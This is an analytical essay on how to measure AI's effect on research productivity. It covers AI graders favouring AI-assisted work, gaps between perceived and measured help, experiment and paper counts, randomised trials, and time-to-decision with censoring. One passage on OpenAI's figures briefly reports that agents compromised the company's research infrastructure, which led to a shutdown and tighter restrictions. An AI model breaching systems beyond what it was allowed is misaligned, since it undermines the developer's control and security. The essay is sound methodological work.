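Chen and colleagues looked for the same favouritism by comparing teams with and without AI. Averaged over all six ratings, GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted proposals 3.90 and the others 3.76, a difference of 0.13 points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.25). The human panel gave both groups an average of 3.605.

GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.29 points higher than the panel did, and the unassisted proposals 0.16 points higher. As with raters who suspect AI use, only the part of the error that differs between arms biases the result. The shared 0.16 points cancel out, and the remaining 0.13 points of error look like a benefit of AI.

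A larger study would reduce random errors but not this one. With 1,000 proposals in each arm and the same errors, GPT-4.1's scores would put the uplift between about 0.11 and 0.16 points. The study would report a precise and statistically significant benefit that the human panel did not find.

A grader can agree closely with the panel overall and still score AI-assisted proposals too high. If a grader reproduced the panel's scores exactly, except for adding 0.2 points to every AI-assisted proposal, it would overstate the uplift by 0.2 points. Its correlation with the panel would still be 0.98 if half the proposals were AI-assisted and the panel's scores had a standard deviation of 0.55.

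The evidence that GPT-4.1 favours AI-assisted work is suggestive but not firm. When each proposal counts once, the difference between its errors on AI-assisted proposals and its errors on the others has a p-value of 0.059. The p-value falls to 0.011 in an analysis that uses all six ratings of each proposal, but those ratings overlap. The two groups also mostly answered different research questions. Nearly two-thirds of the difference comes from ratings of broad applicability, where GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the panel rated them 0.16 points lower.

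### Do AI graders prefer AI writing?

One possible cause is *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own text too highly. It is hard to prove because the model's text may simply be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes.

Organisers can check for self-preference by adding a grader from another developer. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and the two ranked idea-generating systems in similar orders (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.83 in two comparisons). But when the systems differed only in their underlying model, each grader put a model from its own developer first. This happened in only one comparison, so it may be a coincidence.

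Adding a grader from a second developer does little to reduce bias if all models favour AI text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for writing by models, with no detectable extra preference for their own. The graders that favoured GPT-5.5's questions also came from other developers, Google and DeepSeek. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study of ICLR 2026 in which AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. In that study, a mostly stylistic rewrite of 60 papers, with no new experiments, raised the AI reviewers' scores. A grader with this bias would give the AI arm higher scores for research quality because its prose was smoother.

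Some evidence that AI graders favour AI-written work is weaker than it looks. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones. For the 15 pairs with the largest gaps, people preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%. Choosing these pairs picks out the AI reviewers' worst mistakes, so AI reviewers and people probably disagree less on a typical pair.

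*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* reports that reviews written with AI help scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, and human-written papers 0.25 points higher. The larger increase for AI-assisted papers doesn't necessarily show a preference for AI writing. Those papers had lower scores to begin with, and the reviews written with AI help gave more middling scores, which would raise lower-scoring papers more.

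### The case for AI graders

A fixed model with fixed instructions can score both arms' work on the same day, so its standards don't drift as a panel's might over several weeks. Other researchers can read the instructions, change one sentence and run the grading again, which they can't do with people who remember the proposals. Chen and colleagues published their instructions, which told the four AI graders not to inflate scores, but three still scored above the panel on average.

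This consistency depends on keeping the same model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 AI graders on 2,377 essays. The harshest and most lenient graders were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. Changing a model's version shifted its severity in all five cases tested, by up to 133 points. A study should therefore record the exact version and use it to score both arms in one batch.

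### Correcting a grader with human ratings

Experts don't have to read everything to reveal an error that differs between arms. They can rate a random sample from each arm, and the analyst can then correct that arm's average:

corrected average = grader's average for all the work − average of (grader's score − experts' score) in the sample.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this method, called prediction-powered inference, for yes-or-no ratings and shows that it gives the right answer on average at any sample size. With Chen and colleagues' figures, subtracting 0.29 from one arm and 0.16 from the other removes GPT-4.1's false lead. A single correction for both arms would subtract the same amount from each, so the lead would remain.

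*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested such corrections in about 3.7 million simulated comparisons with no real difference. The corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate, while tests on the raw AI scores did not. The paper sets a minimum of 15 human-rated items, because with very few, the correction can do worse than using the human ratings alone.

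*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, checked its AI grader against human raters. The grader scored documents 4.9 points too high, apparently by similar amounts in both groups, so the error should mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. However, only 61 documents had complete human ratings, which may be too few to reveal a modest difference in the grader's error between the groups. The grader also gave longer documents higher scores (a correlation of 0.65 on one task), which would be a serious problem in a study where AI access made documents longer.

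The amount of expert time saved depends on *r*, the correlation between the grader and the experts' average within an arm. If the grader scores far more work than the experts do, and the analyst gives its scores the best possible weight, *m* expert-rated proposals carry as much information as

m / (1 − r²)

would without the grader. At GPT-4.1's 0.42, 100 expert-rated proposals are worth about 121. At 0.59, roughly what GPT-6 Astra achieved, they are worth about 153. The experts' own disagreement limits the gain. With three raters and an ICC of 0.3, the highest possible *r* is 0.75, which would make 100 proposals worth about 229. AI graders can therefore stretch a panel's time, but a study still needs the panel.

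### What researchers notice about their own work

Researchers can report things that a proposal doesn't show, such as an hour spent checking a method. The students in Chen and colleagues' study got less of a speed-up from AI than they expected but found it more helpful than expected. They also said that refining its output took less effort than they had expected (3.21 against 3.60 on a five-point scale). Their average confidence in using AI for research fell from 3.71 to 3.50, but the new wording alone could have lowered it, because a score of 4 meant "confident" in the first survey and "mostly" in the second.

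The gap between expected and experienced benefit measures how much AI surprised the students, not how much it helped them. They rated it between moderately and very helpful. The panel gave both kinds of team nearly equal scores, which is consistent with the students' ratings if human partners helped just as much.

In *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 54 researchers to develop proposals with one of three versions of an AI system. One version did most of the work itself, and the other two gave users more control. Average effort scores were almost the same, at 50.4, 52.6 and 51.6 from least to most control. Ratings of how well the system supported creativity did not differ significantly either, but the study would have needed 160 people to detect a medium-sized effect.

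The interviews were more informative. Participants said that coming up with ideas took little effort, but that they then had to check the citations, methods and feasibility of proposals they had not reasoned through themselves. One described taking on "a reviewer mindset". A single effort score can miss this shift, because less effort spent on coming up with ideas can offset more effort spent on checking them.

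The interviews can't show whether total effort rose or fell, because everyone interviewed used AI and could compare it only with their memory of working alone. They also can't show whether the checking was any good. One PhD student could not tell whether a method the system suggested suited the research question, so could hardly judge how much the suggestion had helped.

### The gap between perceived and measured help

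In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took about 20% longer with AI, and they judged its effect on their time 40 percentage points too favourably. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025. METR estimates that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). These figures probably understate the gain, because many developers who did not want to work without AI stayed out of the study.

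METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers produced much larger figures. The median respondent reported working three times as fast and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Each person's answers were fairly consistent, but that doesn't show they were accurate. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

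Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains, since they may give less biased answers.

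METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data as well as interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR found AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI's contribution to research. This is similar to the upper survey figure for value but does not confirm it, because survey respondents estimated the value of one person's work, while METR estimated the pace of overall progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

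A trial can test self-reports by asking participants to estimate their gain and comparing the estimates with the measured difference between arms. METR knows of only one study that has done this with the same people and the same measure, its own 2025 trial, in which programmers using early-2025 tools overestimated their gain by 40 points. Subtracting 40 points from a scientist's estimate today would make little sense, because the error may be quite different for other work and newer models.

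## What do experiments and papers per researcher show?

Throughput figures depend on what counts as one experiment or paper and which researchers are included. Those decisions can change a figure severalfold, even when the data come from computer logs and publication databases, which don't depend on researchers' memories or raters' tastes as self-reports and ratings do.

### What counts as one experiment

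Suppose a machine learning team compares three training methods. It tries each method with four settings, and runs each setting five times from different random starting points to see how much the results vary by chance. The team has launched 60 runs, tested 12 configurations, compared three methods and answered one question. A report could give any of those numbers as the number of experiments.

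In a hypothetical laboratory with 40 researchers, 25 launched at least one run last month. The laboratory's log lists 1,000 runs. Of these, 200 crashed, 300 repeated another run from a new starting point, and an AI agent launched 250 while searching for good settings. If these groups don't overlap, 250 runs remain.

| Runs included | Total | Per active experimenter (25 people) | Per researcher (40 people) |
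|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 40 | 25 |
| Without crashes | 800 | 32 | 20 |
| Also without repeats | 500 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Also without automatic launches | 250 | 10 | 6.25 |

The highest figure is more than six times the lowest, and most of the figures can be reasonably defended. Researchers usually learn nothing about the question from a crashed run, but a run that finishes and shows that an idea doesn't work is a result and should be counted. Repeats protect against lucky results, so leaving them out makes a careful laboratory look slow. Automatic launches matter most when the aim is to measure AI's help, because an agent can start hundreds of runs overnight whether or not anyone needs them.

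Even a fixed definition can mislead if AI changes who runs experiments. Suppose the 25 active experimenters run 10 experiments each, and AI then enables ten managers to run two each. The total rises from 250 to 270, but the average per active experimenter falls from 10 to 7.7. Dividing by all 40 researchers instead gives a rise from 6.25 to 6.75.

For an uplift study, the most useful unit to count is probably a question with a planned comparison, which the researcher writes down before starting any runs. The 60 runs above would then count as one experiment in both arms, however many an agent added.

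### OpenAI's September and November figures

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter had risen through the year and in August reached its highest monthly level since tracking began in January 2025. The rise coincided with growing use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But OpenAI added that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, so the count would probably have risen somewhat even without better agents.

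The September report defines a "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It doesn't define an "experiment" or an "active experimenter", so readers can't place the record in a row or column of a table like the one above.

The missing definitions matter more because of the record's timing. On July 20, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a training service, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Until August 6, most of the computing used for one kind of training for its Astra models was meant to test the new safety and security measures. On August 7, the company restricted Astra further. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models for this kind of training fell by 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the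 loss.

Researchers seem to have switched to experiments they were still allowed to run. Some of those may have been second choices, but each would count the same as the experiment it replaced. The count might also include the security tests, which are useful but a different kind of work from improving a model.

On the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, pointed out that by November experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out in OpenAI's second report, while researchers' use of coding agents had grown by about 900% since July. Lines of code per contributor had risen just as steeply. Grendel1209 doubted that lines of code track productivity closely. If they did, the code figures would mean that researchers had become eight times as productive.

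Several things could explain the gap between code and experiments. Researchers may have run short of computing power, the agents may have spent their time on monitoring and repairs, or each experiment may have become larger. OpenAI had warned in September that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. A flat number of experiments is consistent with that warning, but research could still have improved, because researchers who choose their experiments better may need fewer of them.

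### Why running time is an input

OpenAI also reports that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. By October the figure was 5.7 per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Running time measures how much agent work researchers use, not how much research they produce. If a faster agent finishes a two-hour job in 30 minutes, running time falls by 75% but the result is the same. If a researcher sets four agents to work on one problem and discards three of their answers, running time quadruples. An agent that gets stuck and keeps retrying all night also adds hours. On the September figure, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times the running time gives 3.1 times the scientific output.

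Spending has similar problems. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. That fits Emberson's estimate for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But spending also rises when people switch to a more expensive model, and staff who don't pay those prices themselves have less reason to economise.

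OpenAI's November report lists agent usage under "inputs" and lines of code and experiments under "outputs". Experiments are an output of the people who run them but also an input to what the company learns, and it can learn a great deal or nothing from any one experiment.

Agents' success rate on the tasks researchers give them is closer to a result. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents can also succeed at tasks that weren't worth doing, and researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement.

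### What else a laboratory could track

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend in their summary for companies don't include a count of experiments or papers, but several would help explain such a count. These differ a lot in the effort they take.

| Proposed measure | What it could add to an experiment count | Effort |
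|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Whether the number of people in the denominator changed | Relatively low |
| Distribution of computing power | Whether a larger share went to experiments | Relatively low |
| Capital share: the part of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, and not on staff | Whether the company is replacing people's work with machines' | Relatively low |
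| Researchers' time allocation | Whether time saved on running experiments went into designing or checking them | Somewhat higher |
| Retrospective checks on oversight | How many defects in AI-produced work got past reviewers | The highest of the oversight measures |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | Whether AI caused a difference | Much higher than for surveys or tests of AI models |

The easiest measures to collect mostly describe research inputs. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, since each has weaknesses that others can offset. For example, if experiments per researcher and computing power per researcher both rose by 60%, little of the increase in experiments could be attributed to AI agents.

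Anthropic uses another kind of measure, an index of the share of its research that AI leads. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by how long they would take people, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It measures how much work has moved from people to AI, not how much more the company gets done. If Claude did a quarter of the staff's work at the same speed and quality, and the staff worked fewer hours as a result, the index would be 25% but output would stay the same.

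### Sixteen experiments that teach as much as ten

Suppose a researcher runs 10 experiments a month and 30% of them are informative. With AI she runs 16, of which 20% are informative. Her useful yield is the number of experiments multiplied by the informative share:

without AI: 10 × 0.30 = 3.0

with AI: 16 × 0.20 = 3.2

The count has risen by 60% and the useful yield by about 7%. If the informative share had fallen to 18.75%, the yield would not have risen.

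A fall like this is plausible because researchers with limited time tend to run their most promising experiments first. When AI makes experiments easier to set up, the extra ones they run are less promising. If the original 10 experiments still yield 3.0 useful results in this example, the six extra ones yield only 0.2, or one useful result per 30 experiments.

The extra results also take time to read and discuss. If each takes half a day, the researcher now spends eight days a month on this instead of five, and gets 0.4 useful results per day instead of 0.6. AI might also help her choose better experiments. If 40% of ten experiments were informative, she would get 4.0 useful results, a third more than before, but the number of experiments would stay the same.

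The change in the count is much easier to detect than the change in the yield. If monthly counts vary only by chance (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events), a study with 80% power would need about six researcher-months per arm to detect the rise from 10 to 16, and about 1,200 to detect the rise from 3.0 to 3.2. Differences between researchers would raise both numbers, but a small study could still easily find a large and highly significant increase in experiments and provide almost no evidence about whether they were useful.

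### Deciding in advance what "informative" means

Researchers who decide after the fact which experiments were informative will probably favor the ones they enjoyed or that worked. Miranda (2026), in a draft essay for students, argues that researchers wrongly grade themselves on whether experiments worked, which is largely outside their control. Miranda thinks a better measure is how fast they reduce uncertainty in a chosen direction.

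A study could turn this into a rule by having researchers record, before and after each experiment, the probability that their hypothesis is true and what they plan to do next. The experiment counts as informative if the probability moves by at least 20 percentage points or the plan changes. This would include a failed experiment that makes someone drop a project, but not a success that everyone expected.

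Changing a belief and reducing uncertainty are not quite the same, however. Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no question by its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where *p* is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls towards zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. A result that moves a researcher from 50% to 90% removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty. One that moves her from 90% to 50% adds 0.53 bits, although it may have saved her from an expensive mistake. A move from 60% to 40% leaves entropy unchanged. A rule that uses the change in belief gives credit for all three results, so it suits research better than one that rewards only growing certainty.

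The rule also has weaknesses. A researcher who wants a high score can claim to be undecided before every experiment. A faulty result can change a belief as easily as a sound one, so AI that produces convincing errors would look very informative. And confirming a claim that researchers already consider 90% likely may be worthwhile if a large investment depends on it, even though the probability can't rise much.

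Organisers can reduce these problems by fixing the threshold before the study, storing the first record where nobody can edit it, and asking colleagues who don't know which arm each researcher is in to check a sample. They can also revisit some experiments months later to see whether the new belief held up. Researchers in both arms have to keep the same records, because writing down a prediction may itself improve their choice of experiments.

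### Claude Code for 400 social scientists

OpenAI's figures have no comparison group. METR (2026) says the ideal would be to compare researchers' productivity with and without AI, but that it is very difficult to run an experiment that estimates the effect accurately. Researchers have now attempted such an experiment with social scientists, using six months of the participants' own work.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes the trial, which began in March 2026. The company recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. A coding agent can take an idea and a dataset, run an analysis, interpret the output and try again. Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026) adds that the control group had 560 people, all the participants were quantitative social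 scientists in the United States and Canada, and Anthropic registered the outcomes in advance. After six months, 82% of the Claude Code group and 79% of the control group answered the final survey.

The researchers with Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted significantly more papers. Faisal reports an estimated 3.5% increase in papers, with an interval from −6.4% to +14.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers on six dimensions and found no difference in quality.

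Papers may have risen by as much as projects did, since the interval for papers includes 14%, or they may have fallen slightly. The results therefore don't show that AI helps people start research but not finish it.

Six months is also short for a social science project. If a project typically takes a year from start to submission, nearly all the papers counted began before the trial, and the extra projects could not have become papers yet. Claude Code could have sped up the last stages of older projects, but it was free for only two of the six months.

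The 14% is also hard to interpret because participants reported their own projects, and starting one can mean anything from collecting new data to opening an old dataset for an afternoon. If 30% of projects normally succeed and that share fell to 26% among the larger set, the number of successful projects would not rise. A recruitment notice at Columbia University, apparently for this trial, told researchers that they might be randomly assigned access to Claude Code. Those who received access may have felt they should have results to report.

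The control group was not working without AI either:

| Researchers using AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The trial therefore measures the effect of giving researchers a free subscription in a year when their colleagues are adopting the same tools. Among the quantitative social scientists Anthropic surveyed, regular use of coding agents doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October. The effect of having a coding agent compared with having no AI could be much larger than 14%. When some control participants break the rules, a study can divide the measured effect by the difference in use between the two groups. That wouldn't be reliable here because many people in both groups already used some AI, and Claude Code may have helped them by replacing a weaker tool.

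The grader came from the same family of models as the tool, and AI graders often favour AI-assisted writing. If this one did, the equal quality scores could hide a small loss of quality.

### The researchers who already had agents

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents before the trial. These researchers did much better than those who had not, according to figures Faisal reports.

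| Difference from the comparison group | Randomly given Claude Code | Early adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers | +3.5%, not significant | +27% |
| Quality, by AI grader | No clear difference | +0.28 standard deviations |

A study of only the early adopters would have reported that coding agents raise the number of papers by about a quarter and make them better. But that result could be due to *selection*, because the people who chose to use agents may have been more productive to begin with.

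Selection alone can produce such a gap. Suppose 20% of researchers write three papers a year and the rest write two, and AI has no effect on anyone. Half of the prolific researchers and a tenth of the others adopt agents. The adopters then average 2.56 papers and the non-adopters 2.12, so the adopters appear to gain 20%.

The early adopters differed from other researchers. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds men use AI coding agents more* reports that researchers with typically male names used coding agents more than twice as often as those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. Economists had the highest rate of use, at 39%. Economists often post working papers long before publication, so a group with many economists may post more papers for that reason alone. Analysts can adjust for discipline more easily than for ambition or for having an assistant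 who knows how to set up the software.

Selection explains only part of the difference between the two columns, though. Early adopters had used agents for longer and may have become better at using them. They may also have adopted early because agents could help most with their work. The trial estimates the effect on people who had held off until spring 2026, some of whom may have had good reasons to wait.

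### More papers on fewer topics

Papers per author can also rise without researchers writing more papers. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), an analysis of papers posted online, finds that output per author has increased since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but mostly because teams of co-authors have grown. Suppose ten researchers write ten papers a year with two authors each, so each researcher has two papers on average. If teams grow to four, the average rises to four papers, although the ten researchers still write ten. Dividing each paper's credit among its authors gives an average of one paper per researcher in both cases.

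A count of papers would understate the gain if each paper also contained more work than before. Brand found no sign of this in the number of figures, tables or formal results per paper. Mathematical theorems also had no fewer errors than before 2022.

The number of papers also depends on when they are counted, because papers can later be withdrawn. OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts after finding a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

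In the largest study of AI and scientific output, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*). They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI, including machine learning methods that long predate ChatGPT. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But research using AI, taken as a whole, covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

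A threefold difference is far larger than anything in Anthropic's trial, and selection could account for much of it. Large, well-funded groups have more data and more people who can build AI models, and they also publish more. The way researchers are classified can widen the gap too, because people with more papers have more chances to be counted as "AI scientists". If each paper has a 5% chance of using AI and one such paper is enough to qualify, someone with two papers has a 10% chance of being counted and someone with 20 has a 64% chance, even if AI made neither of them more productive.

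The narrowing of topics is a smaller difference, but a count of papers can't detect it. Hao, Xu and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards areas with plenty of data. Each scientist may gain by moving there, while questions with little data get less attention. An uplift study that counts papers should therefore also measure how much the papers' topics overlap, as studies of research ideas do.

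### The materials study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper that seemed to answer most of these objections. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large company that had given 1,018 scientists access, in random order, to an AI tool for discovering materials. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%. Newspapers and well-known economists cited the figures.

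In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper had a large sample, random timing and several outcomes that agreed with one another, but readers couldn't trace the 44% back to a list of materials. Companies often can't publish such lists, but they can let an independent auditor randomly sample the counted experiments or discoveries, find the original record of each one, and recalculate the total.

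## Can time to a decision stand in for completion time?

Even an accurate count of experiments doesn't show how quickly researchers settle their questions. Few questions have a clear finishing time, but someone can record the date when researchers decide to pursue, change or drop a question. *Time to a decision* is the time from when researchers pose the question to that date.

Time to a decision can capture time saved on work that never becomes a paper. A team that drops a hopeless idea after two weeks instead of two months saves about six weeks, even though it publishes nothing. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that AI agents let researchers abandon dead ends sooner by cutting literature surveys and data processing from weeks to days. Its supporting figures come from programming and customer support, and the paper acknowledges that they don't directly measure this kind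 of research. Direct evidence is scarce. The closest studies timed evidence reviews, and no trial seems to have randomly assigned half of its researchers to use AI and recorded when everyone reached a decision.

### Rules to fix before the clock starts

In a trial, researchers should list their questions before the organisers assign each one to an arm. If researchers choose questions after getting AI, they may choose different ones, which would make the arms no longer comparable. The clock should start at assignment, even though a question may then sit untouched for weeks, because AI may get people started sooner. A clock that starts with the first literature search would miss that time saving.

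A decision to pursue a question could mean committing money or staff to it, and a decision to drop it could mean releasing them. Deciding to keep looking doesn't count. A decision to change the question is harder to define, because a team could stop the clock by rewording it. One solution is to count a change only if it alters the main comparison in the planned experiment.

A researcher can decide on any day, while a committee may meet only once a month. If the committee meets on day 30 and AI gets the evidence ready on day 12 instead of day 20, the recorded saving is zero. Organisers can record both the date the evidence is ready and the date of the decision.

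Without a minimum standard of evidence, someone could ask a chatbot whether an idea is promising and decide within the hour. Organisers might require a result from at least one planned comparison, a stated probability that the hypothesis is true, and a written reason for the decision. The standard has to be the same in both arms.

### Questions still open at the end

Some questions will still be open when the study ends. For these questions, the organisers know only that a decision will take longer than, say, 60 days. This is called *censoring*, and leaving those questions out can reverse the result.

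Suppose each arm has ten questions, six easy and four hard. Without AI, researchers decide the easy ones on day 10 and the hard ones on day 40, for an average of 22 days. With AI, they also decide the easy ones on day 10, but the hard ones are still open on day 60. The average over decided questions is then 10 days, so AI seems to have more than halved the time, even though the easy questions took just as long and the hard ones took longer.

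A *survival curve* shows the share of questions still undecided on each day, which keeps the open questions in the analysis. In this example, both curves fall to 40% on day 10. The curve without AI reaches zero on day 40, while the curve with AI stays at 40% through day 60. The area under each curve is the average time a question spent undecided during the 60 days, which is 22 days without AI and 30 with it.

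Questions often join a study at different times, so some are censored earlier than others. The usual method for this, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, multiplies together a factor for each day on which somebody decides:

share still undecided = product of (1 − decided that day / open and under observation just before).

If researchers decide two of ten questions on day 10, the estimated share still undecided falls to 0.8. Three others were added late and are observed only until day 15, which leaves five. If researchers decide one of those five on day 20, the estimate falls to 0.8 × 4/5 = 0.64. Leaving out the three censored questions would give 4/7, or 0.57, which makes decisions look faster than they were.

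The method assumes that censored questions would have progressed like the others. That is reasonable when they are censored because the study ended. The assumption fails when people leave the study because they are stuck, so organisers need to keep following up on questions whose researchers have stopped responding.

Go/no-go decisions in drug development have dates, and company figures show the problem with averaging only successes. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to design drugs, reports taking an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for preclinical development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for traditional methods. The average covers only programmes that produced a candidate between 2021 and 2024, so a slow programme that began in 2023 might not be included. The trade publication BiopharmaTrend adds that the company's 100% success rate in advancing candidates to the next stage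 of testing excludes programmes it chose to discontinue. A study of time to a decision would include discontinued programmes, and AI might help most by getting a programme stopped early.

### Evidence reviews in Norway and Britain

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Improve Evidence Synthesis Production Efficiency* (Rose, Meneses‐Echavez and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest published evidence. It covers 39 reviews of existing research on healthcare and welfare, commissioned from the Norwegian Institute of Public Health between August 2020 and January 2023. The study measured the time from commission to approval for delivery, rather than to publication, because commissioners take two to eight weeks to consider a finished review. Completing a review is similar to reaching a decision in that it can take months and ends when somebody signs it off.

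Reviews that used AI as the institute's support team recommended took 27.6 weeks on average, and those without AI took 28.2. These averages exclude two of the 21 reviews with AI, which had not finished, while all 12 without AI had. Rose and colleagues therefore also ran an analysis that accounted for the unfinished reviews and for some differences between the groups. In that analysis, reviews with AI took an estimated 0.92 times as long as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 1.58, so AI might have nearly halved the time or lengthened it by more than half.

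But the AI reviews took more hours of work, averaging 667 person-hours compared with 291 for the others. This difference was also well within what chance could produce. The institute didn't assign AI at random, and Rose and colleagues suspect that the reviews without it were simpler or more urgent. A study should record both calendar time and hours worked, since a team can finish sooner by adding people.

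The tools mostly ranked and sorted papers and predate the spread of generative AI, so the result is weak evidence about today's systems. It is more useful for estimating how large such a study has to be. Rose and colleagues suggest that a few hundred reviews might be enough to detect a 10% saving in time. Judging by the spread in their data, a study would need closer to 1,000 per arm, unless adjusting for the type of review removes much of the variation.

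Studies of single tasks report much larger savings. *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?* found that 17 of 25 studies reported time savings above 50%, and most of the studies that timed the work timed abstract screening. If screening takes a fifth of the time spent on a review, halving it saves only 10% overall. Some of the Norwegian reviewers saved even less because they had the software rank the papers but still screened thousands of probably irrelevant ones by hand.

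*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports that a system running on the open model gpt-oss-120b went through the stages of a review in 20 hours, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour. The paper calls this "conditional efficiency" and says the models can't yet replace expert judgement. The 20 hours end when the software finishes, which may be well before an expert is willing to rely on the result.

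In a small British comparison, the result depended heavily on when timing stopped. For *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers reviewed the same topic in early 2024, one using tools including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2 and the other working without AI.

| Hours spent | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and selecting studies | 33 | 30 |
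| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| *First draft complete* | *99.5* | *63.5* |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| *Final version complete* | *117.75* | *90.5* |

The time saving fell from 36% at the first draft to 23% by the final version, because the government departments that had ordered the reviews thought the AI-assisted draft was weaker and it needed more revision. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that, with one person per arm, the saving could easily reflect differences between the two people. The two reviews shared only four references, and only two of their three conclusions were similar, so a department might have decided differently depending on which review it received.

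### When a faster decision is a worse one

People can decide faster by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) cites an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen to be just beyond what the AI model did well. Those with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. If the experiment had measured only time, AI would have appeared to help.

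One remedy is to keep following each question and record *reversals*, decisions the team later finds to be wrong. Suppose decisions take 20 days without AI and 12 with it, and the team later finds that 10% of the unaided decisions and 25% of the AI-assisted ones were wrong. Each mistake takes another 30 days to discover, and the team then repeats the work once, at the original speed.

| | Without AI | With AI |
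|---|---|---|
| Days to the first decision | 20 | 12 |
| Average days added by reversals | 0.10 × (30 + 20) = 5 | 0.25 × (30 + 12) = 10.5 |
| Expected days to a lasting decision | 25 | 22.5 |

The saving falls from 40% to 10%. It would disappear if the team reversed 31% of the AI-assisted decisions.

This calculation assumes that the second attempt always gets it right. If each new attempt is as likely to be wrong as the first, and the team keeps going until a decision lasts, the expected time is

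(days per decision + 30 × share wrong) / (1 − share wrong),

which is 25.6 days without AI and 26.0 with it. AI then makes the team slightly slower, even though every single decision comes eight days sooner.

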